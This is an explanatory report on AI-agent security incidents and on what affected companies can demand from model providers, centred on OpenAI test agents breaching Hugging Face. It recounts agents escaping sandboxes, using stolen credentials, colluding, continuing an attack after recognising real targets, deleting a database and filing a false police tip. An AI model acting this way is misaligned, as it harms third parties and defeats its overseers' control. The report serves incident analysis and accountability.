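# Industry responses to AI-agent security incidents: disclosure, repair and compensation from model providers

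## AI-agent incidents, the companies involved and what they can ask for

An AI model is a program, trained on large amounts of text and other data, that produces text, computer code or other output when given an instruction. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. For example, it can read a file, run a command, take in the result and run another command. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls without help, choose its own tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it.

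An agent security incident is an event in which an AI agent gains access, changes data or takes other actions without authorisation from the owner of the affected system. Bad advice from a chatbot does harm when somebody follows it, but an agent with write access can delete a database directly, even if the person in charge never asked it to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the goal, which the human user sets, and the means, which the agent works out and revises as it goes.

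### Why one act can involve several companies

A model provider is the company that trains a model and runs it or sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A deployer is a company that builds an agent on a provider's model, or runs one, for its own purposes. Legal texts define the roles a little differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Union's AI Act separates the provider of the model from the provider of the finished AI system, and uses "deployer" only for whoever uses that system under its own authority.

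Other firms often contribute to an incident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in about nine seconds. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS had put the agent to work on a routine task. Each could bear some of the blame. The model produced a wrong guess about what the deletion would cover. The agent went ahead without the human approval that Cursor's published advice recommends for such operations. Railway's system did not require confirmation. Railway's chief executive pointed out that the agent held an access key with full permissions.

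Reed and colleagues explain that blame spreads easily because a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The user knows the job but may never hear of the weaknesses, because firms earlier in the chain kept them confidential or never noticed them. Some risks also arise only when parts that are harmless separately are combined. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem".

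Writers disagree about how to divide responsibility. Reed and colleagues, considering regulated businesses such as banks, would leave the main responsibility with the firm that uses the agent and give developers a share according to their knowledge and control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts more weight on control, arguing that naming a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. Courts have barely begun to address the question. In an interview for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security called it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. A company with a complaint can therefore expect each firm in the chain to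 blame the next.

### Three kinds of incident

Sometimes the agent belongs to the provider and acts during training or testing. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models assigned to attack fictional targets gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an evaluation contractor (a firm that builds and helps run tests of models), had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

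*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts a provider as the deployer too when its own pre-release test causes the harm. That seems right, since the provider has no customer to pass the complaint to. A contractor may still be involved, but Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement is about repairs and is not an admission of legal liability.

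In other incidents, such as the one at PocketOS, a customer's agent does the damage. The provider has supplied one component of someone else's system and may not know about the incident until it receives a complaint.

Finally, an attacker may use the provider's model as a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaching a seller of online software and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. Such misuse is common. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study.

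How a provider can respond to a complaint depends on the kind of incident. If the provider's own test caused the incident, it cannot blame a customer. If an attacker used its model, the provider can reply that its terms forbade the use, and the dispute is then about whether it should have noticed sooner. These kinds of incident can overlap. When an outsider plants instructions in material that a customer's agent reads, the incident is partly a customer incident and partly an attack.

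### Where a company stands, and what gives it leverage

A paying customer has a contract with the provider, or with a firm that resells the provider's model inside its own product. An affected third party is a company that was harmed by an agent but has no contract covering that agent's use. A supplier is a company whose software or service the agent used during the incident. Railway was a supplier to PocketOS, and PyPI, the public registry of Python software, was a supplier in one of Anthropic's three incidents. In that incident, a Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, 15 real systems ran it, and Anthropic later notified the PyPI team.

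One company can hold two of these positions at once. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. Hugging Face was both OpenAI's supplier and a third party affected by its agents, but during those three days the two companies knew only about the supplier relationship.

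In the table below, a liability cap is a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover specified losses or legal claims that fall on the other.

| Source of leverage | Paying customer | Affected third party | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Terms may promise notice, support or an indemnity, and usually include a liability cap | No contract covers the agent's use | Terms of service bind the provider or deployer if it holds an account |
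| Statute | Can complain to a regulator, and may have reporting duties of its own | Can complain to a regulator or the police | Can complain to a regulator or the police |
| Civil claim | Breach of contract, perhaps negligence | Negligence or unauthorised access, with no agreed cap | Breach of its terms of service, negligence or unauthorised access |
| Publicity | Works, but strains a relationship the customer may need | Often the quickest lever | Works, but draws attention to the supplier's own safeguards |
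| Withdrawal of business | Can change provider if its agent runs on other models | Has no business to withdraw | Can suspend accounts or block the agent |

The affected third party has the weakest formal position, although it never chose to take the risk. Staufer and colleagues similarly write that when agents browse the web, site owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it.

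Statutes mostly give enforcement powers to authorities, so an injured company has to persuade an authority to act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives private parties no right to sue under it. The Act also leaves the makers of tools that agents use outside its core categories and relies on contracts to cover them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective software and components. But it compensates only natural persons, so a company that has lost its database needs another basis for a claim. In the United States, President Trump's new AI task force declared on October 9, 2026 that "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Eastland reports that the task force threatened consequences without naming any. A company can quote the declaration in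 a letter, but it would need a law to bring a claim.

Companies can threaten civil claims more credibly than they could a year ago. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Until that question is settled, a provider cannot count on a quick dismissal, though a claimant may still lose.

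Publicizing an incident costs little and can bring help quickly. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane described the deletion in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. The chief executive of Railway, the hosting company, got in touch the next day, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact. Leib's story, however, includes no response from Cursor or Anthropic to requests for comment.

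Switching to another model provider is hard for most customers. Only 9 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied explicitly let the user choose among models from different providers, and nearly all of the 30 relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A large customer whose agent supports several providers can credibly threaten to leave, but most others would have to replace the agent as well as the model.

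### The demands, in order

A company that suffers an agent security incident can make six demands of the provider, listed here roughly in the order it needs answers.

1. Notice tells the company that something has happened, while it can still change its credentials and close the way in.
2. Reports to authorities put the facts before someone with power to compel answers, and can lead to warnings for other victims.
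3. Logs show what the agent touched. The most useful log is the trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's run: its instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results.
4. A root-cause report explains why the incident happened and why existing safeguards did not prevent it, which a bare sequence of events leaves open.
5. Restrictions and repair change what the agent can do from now on. They begin with containment, the immediate steps that stop an incident from continuing, such as ending runs and revoking credentials. Remediation is the lasting part: fixing the cause, restoring what the agent damaged and preventing a repeat.
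6. Money moves the loss from the company that suffered it to someone else.

The later demands depend on the earlier ones. A company that never received notice will not ask for logs, and without logs it will struggle to prove how much money it lost. Notice can also be the only way a company learns of an incident. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected anything.

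### How agent incidents differ from ordinary breaches

After an ordinary breach, the victim's own logs are usually the best evidence anyone will get, because the intruder is gone and won't answer questions. After an agent incident, the other party is often an established company with a record of the whole run. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events from its intrusion but still didn't know who was responsible when it published its disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers by which a website could recognise them. Outsiders who wanted an independent view of what OpenAI's models had done had to examine the record at OpenAI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood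 Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. The provider does not always hold a full record, since a deployer may run the tools itself or have an agreement under which the provider stores nothing.

The agent's reasoning is also part of the evidence. Many models write out intermediate text before they act, and Anthropic relied on that text to argue that its models had mostly taken real systems for part of an exercise. Some of that text weakens the argument, because in all four runs against one organisation the reasoning eventually identified the target as real, yet the attack continued. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep such text for investigators, but caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker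 evidence. Crane published the Cursor agent's apology, in which it "admitted" to guessing, but Reed and colleagues warn that a model will produce a plausible account of itself on request, true or not.

An incident can also happen without anyone intending it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Intent is clear enough when an attacker is directing the agent. Without intent, any complaint under computer-crime laws that require it is weaker, and the dispute shifts to carelessness. Reed and colleagues observe that legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on what its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. A provider that is open about what it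 failed to do can therefore help the other side's case. Anthropic, for example, says that checking every path to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented its three incidents or made them less likely.

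## What Hugging Face asked of OpenAI and what it received

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running two of its models through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other was a research model it never planned to release, and agents built on that model did most of what followed. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the tasks and went there to get them.

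### The intrusion of July 11 to 13

In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems (the live ones that serve its users) took place from July 11 to 13. A timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) starts on July 9, apparently because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services.

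The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet, combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and used what they gained at each step to reach the next. They ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging. They went from one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

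Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. One agent did alter a private code repository, but the change never reached production. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

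The known harm to Hugging Face was mostly exposed secrets and lost staff time. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later made two public demands of OpenAI but did not put a price on that work in either.

### A disclosure without a culprit

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous agent system. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind it. It thought the model could be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. It did not consider that the attack might have come from a leading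 American laboratory's own test. "We don't think about a company like OpenAI," Delangue said later.

The police report was therefore not a move against OpenAI. Delangue has described it as something a company has to do after such an attack. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, and what it has done with the report is not public.

According to the disclosure, commercial models refused to help Delangue's staff analyse the attack because the models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This experience explains much of what Delangue later asked for. The account was true, but it also served Hugging Face's business, which is hosting open models.

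### OpenAI finds the link

On July 19, two days after OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer, one of its monitoring tools alerted it to agents behaving strangely inside its own research network. While investigating on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

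Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. When the two companies compared their findings, they saw that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were likely responsible.

OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly on July 21, in a post where it also said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate about the July 19 alarm but gives OpenAI too much credit, because by its own later account, the activity that set off the alarm played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, as Fortune reported, and Hugging Face had disclosed it first.

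Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI offered Hugging Face preliminary findings, joint forensic work and a place in its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. It did not explain how its controls had failed or how the two models had worked together.

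### Calls for disclosure from outside

Within three days, other people were asking for more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected their questions on July 24.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. She also wanted to know how all AI companies use their own models internally, before any product exists. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. An agent that hands parts of a job to other agents may not know what they are doing, so Schulman asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether its helpers had drifted from its aims. He also asked, "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist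 at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. The security company Penligent published a table of eight aspects of the attack that it considered undisclosed, including what the agents had been told to do and why they had picked Hugging Face.

Most of these questions concern the agents' reasoning and OpenAI's controls. Hugging Face could not have answered them from its own logs, which recorded what the agents did on its servers but not what OpenAI had asked them to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on July 23 that the company was still investigating. On July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" but gave no date.

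### The two demands of July 25

In his first formal response, Delangue had thanked OpenAI. OpenAI included his statement at the end of its admission, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported it as praise for OpenAI's collaboration. But the statement also included the criticism that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue also announced that he was flying to San Francisco for "a little chat with that 'rogue agent'".

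Hugging Face's CEO met OpenAI's executives. On July 25 he posted on X what he had asked them for, under the heading of "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to release the rogue agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened", and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. "The first autonomous agent cyberattack is an unprecedented event," he wrote, and it deserved an unprecedented response.

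His tone had changed in four days, but his opinion of secrecy was the same. By then, well-known people in OpenAI's field were putting pressure on the company, so it was a good time to ask. OpenAI could also have ignored a private request more easily.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, which went beyond what it needed for its own repairs. To close the security holes, it had to know what the agents had touched on its systems, and OpenAI could tell it that privately. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, explains that researchers could use published traces to reconstruct events without relying on a company's account of itself, and might spot moments when a person could have stepped in. OpenAI would first have to remove passwords and details of exploitable flaws. Delangue accepted that, and told Forlini (2026), for *OpenAI agents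 passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, that he had asked for redacted traces.

### Why computing power, and why no lawsuit

Delangue wanted the $100 million in computing power for defensive tools, built "with the best open and closed models". None of it would have repaid Hugging Face's own expenses, although headlines treated the demand as a bill for damages. The company would presumably still have benefited, since the community in question works on its platform. The purpose also follows from the July investigation, in which defenders with an urgent job found that the best commercial models refused their requests.

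The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* gives a more practical reason for avoiding cash, which is that computing power is the currency OpenAI has most of. Providing it may also cost OpenAI less than $100 million. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin. At that margin, $100 million of computing at customer prices would cost OpenAI about $30 million, though the demand doesn't specify how to value the computing. For comparison, by early August OpenAI had used 3 million hours of processor time investigating the incident, time that experts valued at $4 million to $15 million.

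The Next Web also argues that the demand depends on calling this the first autonomous agent attack. It reasons that a fund for defences makes sense if a machine escaped by itself, because the whole field then has a new problem, but that if an engineer set up a test badly, as some security researchers suspected, OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". The last point seems wrong, because carelessness is the usual reason for making one company pay another, and a careless OpenAI would owe Hugging Face more than an apology. Carelessness would not, however, justify a fund for everybody else. Delangue had asked for the remedy that fits a new kind of danger, although a claim for his own company's costs would have been easier to justify.

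On July 31 CNN asked him whether he would sue if the money did not come. "We don't want to," he replied (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said that AI needed collaboration more than conflict, and that Hugging Face, "a tiny startup with like 200 people", had neither the legal resources nor the will for a court case. He described "good conversations" with OpenAI and said it had been a good partner before the intrusion. He also said that "this cyberattack is a crime" and that the law must hold companies accountable for such mistakes. Novak took this as a hint that OpenAI could face serious consequences, but it was a fairly mild one, given that Hugging Face did not want to sue.

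The argument from Hugging Face's size no longer held after its sale to the chipmaker Nvidia for about $13 billion, which Fortune covered on September 3 in *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). A company with that owner can afford lawyers and is a less sympathetic candidate for donated computing power. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lawsuit that month came from an advocacy group rather than Hugging Face, and that OpenAI calls it without merit.

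### What Delangue added on "Face the Nation"

Two days after the CNN interview, Delangue appeared on CBS's Sunday politics programme. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) shows that he talked about rules for the whole industry and that the $100 million did not come up.

He wanted "mandatory disclosures" of cyberattacks by agents, so that everyone could learn from them. He also explained that traces meant both what the engineers asked the agents to do and the steps the agents then took. An outsider would need both, not just a log of the agents' actions, to judge whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake. This is a better argument for publication than "radical transparency", because the answer affects who should pay and what needs fixing.

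His own guess was human error. He compared OpenAI's agents to a dishwasher, which people leave to run without checking each step, and which makes a mess if someone puts in the wrong product. The comparison is sensible, but it does not fit well with his post from a week earlier about an unprecedented autonomous attack.

The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, asked Delangue about a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. He did not support it, pointing out that the models that broke into his company were unreleased, so controls on releases would not have stopped them. He preferred wider access to open models, which had let his team defend itself. By late August he was asking for a law requiring AI companies to publish agent traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the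 Hugging Face breach*.

### What OpenAI has given since

OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27, and The Next Web saw little reason for it to do so. Full traces would show competitors how its models behave with the safeguards off, and a $100 million payment would set a price for a kind of accident that was likely to happen again. Nobody could compel OpenAI to agree, either. Redacting the traces could partly address the first concern. The concern about setting a price is harder to address, and it looked more serious by July 30, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own.

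OpenAI kept releasing information in pieces. On July 28 it added seven points to its original post. It named the outside software through which the agents had reached the internet, which Hugging Face had not identified, and reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It also contributed to Hugging Face's technical account. On August 5 two OpenAI employees described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Many viewers praised their candour, but Forlini noted that companies normally put such details in writing. The written report was still three weeks away. Delangue's criticism grew sharper. He said he did not know why leading laboratories failed to check their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring".

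Only a small group received the traces themselves. Redwood Research, which investigated alongside METR, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so Greenblatt's organisation could pursue questions like his directly. The investigators took no payment, though METR disclosed that OpenAI set the range of dates they were to cover. This was more access than a company under threat of litigation might be expected to give. But Delangue had asked for access for "the entire research community", and everyone else had to rely on what OpenAI and the investigators published.

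OpenAI's public statement of August 26 includes short extracts from the agents' reasoning and from their messages to one another, which partly answer Schulman. One agent wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and declined to join. Because OpenAI selected the extracts, they do not show how common either reaction was.

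A month later, a group of outside researchers published traces of a sort without OpenAI's help. They gathered material the agents had left on public websites into a redacted dataset that anyone can download. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, presents the dataset and reports many previously undescribed kinds of agent behaviour, which shows that there was more to learn after OpenAI's report. Because the work rests on public evidence, it cannot replace OpenAI's own record of what the engineers asked for and how each agent reasoned.

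OpenAI does not appear to have publicly committed to providing the computing power Hugging Face asked for. On September 3, the day of the Nvidia news, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a programme ten times as large. It promised $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, training and technical support, with the aim that defenders would use up the subsidised access within six months. Those with priority include water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and people who maintain open-source software, some of whom surely use Hugging Face.

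OpenAI's announcement hardly counts as agreement to Hugging Face's demand. It mentions neither the company nor the demand, OpenAI decides who qualifies, and defenders receive access to OpenAI's products. Delangue had wanted computing power that could also run open models, so that defenders would not depend on a provider's filters. Still, both plans are based on the idea that AI companies should pay to strengthen other people's defences, and OpenAI adopted that idea within six weeks of his post.

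### OpenAI's view of the incident

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, before it knew the full story, and said it was sharing preliminary findings to help other defenders. A company more worried about lawsuits might have waited for its lawyers to finish their review. OpenAI's engineers then worked with Hugging Face's on the forensics.

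OpenAI also maintains that the agents were trying to pass a test and that their actions were "unintended". Delangue does not dispute that, and OpenAI does not offer it as a full excuse. In its August statement, OpenAI concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that staff should have acted on earlier warning signs.

OpenAI also argues that the agents were unlike anything it sells. They ran without the security filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews that surround its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This should partly reassure its customers, but one of the two models was on sale, and agents running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server and read private data there. The difference was the safeguards around the model, which OpenAI had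 chosen to remove. How the product behaves hardly matters to Hugging Face, because the damage came from the test.

### Each demand and its result

OpenAI has not publicly refused any of the requests below. It granted those it could meet on its own terms and has said nothing publicly about the most expensive one. The first row covers help that Hugging Face received before Delangue made his demands.

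| Demand | Who made it | Result | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the investigation and defences | Not among the public demands | Granted | Joint forensic work from July 20 onward, a contribution to Hugging Face's technical account, and trusted access |
| A detailed account of the incident | Toner and others | Granted, after five weeks | A conference talk on August 5 and a written report on August 26 |
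| The agents' traces, for all researchers | Delangue; Schulman asked for a transcript | Partly granted | Over a thousand transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, selected extracts for everyone else |
| Answers about collusion and the agents' reasoning | Greenblatt, Schulman | Partly granted | Described how the agents coordinated, and let outside investigators examine their reasoning |
| $100 million of computing power for the Hugging Face community | Delangue | Unanswered | No public commitment; a separate $1 billion programme for defenders does not mention Hugging Face |
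| Outside visibility into how AI companies use their models internally | Toner | Unanswered | Promised closer monitoring of its own tests, by its own staff |
| A legal duty to disclose agent attacks and publish traces | Delangue, from August | Not OpenAI's to grant | Needs legislation, which the White House task force's declaration of October 9 is not |

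## Getting the provider to notify affected companies

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems without help, but other companies may depend on the provider to tell them about one. Without Anthropic's message in July, the organisations whose systems its models had entered might still be using credentials that a Claude model had copied.

### What a useful notice contains

A notified company first has to shut the agent out and find out what it did. The notice should therefore list the accounts and systems the agent touched, the times of its first and last activity (with the time zone, so that staff can search their own logs), and every password, key or access token the agent held or could have read. It should name someone who can answer technical questions. It should also state what the provider has not yet established, because the company may otherwise assume that any system not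 mentioned is safe.

Agents also copy things to unexpected places, and the notice should say where. OpenAI's technical report describes agents posting Hugging Face credentials on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, where agents in other test runs found and used them. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one on Hugging Face's site. A notice that listed only the systems entered would have missed such copying. The notice should also list anything the agent left behind, such as a new account or an uploaded software package.

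A provider rarely knows all this on the first day, but it should write to affected companies anyway. OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face on July 20 was only about some stored credentials, and Hugging Face's reply helped reveal the connection. If OpenAI had waited to write until it understood where the credentials came from, it would have been waiting for information that Hugging Face had.

A late notice can do far more harm than a mistaken one, given how quickly the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. Some may argue for waiting because early notices are sometimes wrong, but a mistaken warning leads only to some wasted staff time and a few needless password changes. Lawyers may also worry that an early notice will read as a confession, but one sentence saying that it admits no liability addresses most of that concern.

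OpenAI has itself had to wait for a supplier to send details of a breach. On November 9, 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with usage analytics. BeyondMachines, a site that covers security incidents, reports that Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and handed over the affected dataset on November 25. Until it had the dataset, OpenAI could not tell its own customers whether the attacker had taken their names and email addresses.

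A prompt notice helps only if it reaches someone who believes it. An unexpected email about stolen passwords looks like fraud, and small organisations often have nobody assigned to read it. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three affected organisations when it published its account. A company can make itself easier to reach by listing a security contact on its website and having someone check the messages sent there. A provider can let the recipient confirm the notice through an address on the provider's own site.

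### How long providers have taken

The table counts days from the first known act against the affected party. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | First known act | Private notice | Provider's publication | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 20 (9 days) | July 21 (10 days) | Hugging Face detected it |
| Storage account and Modal customer's application (OpenAI) | July 9 | OpenAI promised direct notices, without dates | July 28 (19 days) | Investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion |
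| Earlier activity on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | May 13 | September (about 120 days) | August 26, in part (105 days) | An outside researcher found the fuller extent |
| Three organisations attacked during tests (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | July 27 (at least 88 days for the earliest) | July 30 (at least 91 days) | Anthropic reviewed its old test runs |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 18 | October 7 (81 days) | October 9 (83 days) | Anthropic told the police |

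Where the date of discovery is known, most of the delay in notifying affected companies came before the provider discovered the incident. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday. OpenAI told Hugging Face that it was likely responsible the day after the alarm that started its investigation. A contract requiring notice within three days of discovery would have changed almost nothing in either case, but finding the incidents sooner would have helped.

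It can also be hard to say when a provider discovered an incident. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. The same day, agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and run a small application on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. But the company had a sign in May that its agents were reaching the internet, and checking which sites they had used might have led it to the activity on Hugging Face.

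OpenAI now says that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It aims to alert its security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something, but the August report sets no deadline for notifying outsiders. The report says only that a new procedure will establish who decides on "affected-party notifications where appropriate".

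### The false tip in Philadelphia

The longest delay with exact dates followed an incident that did almost no technical damage. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

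The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic wrote to them. They then found it in the records of their unsolved murder website and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though the delay was closer to three months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, two days before the company published its report.

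Anthropic had begun a large review of its test runs on July 23, five days after the tip. The review covered cybersecurity tests, in which models should have had no internet access, but the tip concerned a different kind of test, in which the model was supposed to browse. A provider can therefore miss an incident even if it has truthfully said that it reviewed its records. A company that receives such an assurance should ask which runs the review covered and what the reviewers looked for.

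Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved in the incidents it reported on October 9. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the organisations unnamed at the request of some of them. The Philadelphia police chose to make their own public statement. It seems right to tell the affected party first, then ask whether it wants to be named, and then publish.

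### Who should receive the notice

OpenAI's July 28 update did not name the four outside services where its agents got into accounts. The agents used one account to store data and another to relay traffic, and only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly".

The relay appears to have been a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Reuters reported that compromise earlier the same day, according to Claims Journal (2026). Modal told Axios that the weakness was in the customer's code and that its own platform "was not compromised in any way" (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). If so, the injured party was the customer rather than Modal, since an agent had taken control of the customer's application and used it to attack somebody else.

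A promise to notify service owners doesn't ensure that account holders, who have to change their passwords, are told promptly. A service may be slow to pass the message on, or may not see the matter as its problem. The provider should write to both, and where it can't identify the account holder, it should ask the service to forward the notice and confirm that it has done so.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

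In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 13 and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that other researchers who examined the evidence thought the agents appeared to be looking for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded.

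OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed the May 13 event and that it had privately notified Hugging Face of what Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Both statements can be true, but the report described an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file. That description gave readers little reason to check the servers for test files. A notice that gives the right date but omits half of what happened can be worse than none, because the recipient may check the wrong thing and stop there.

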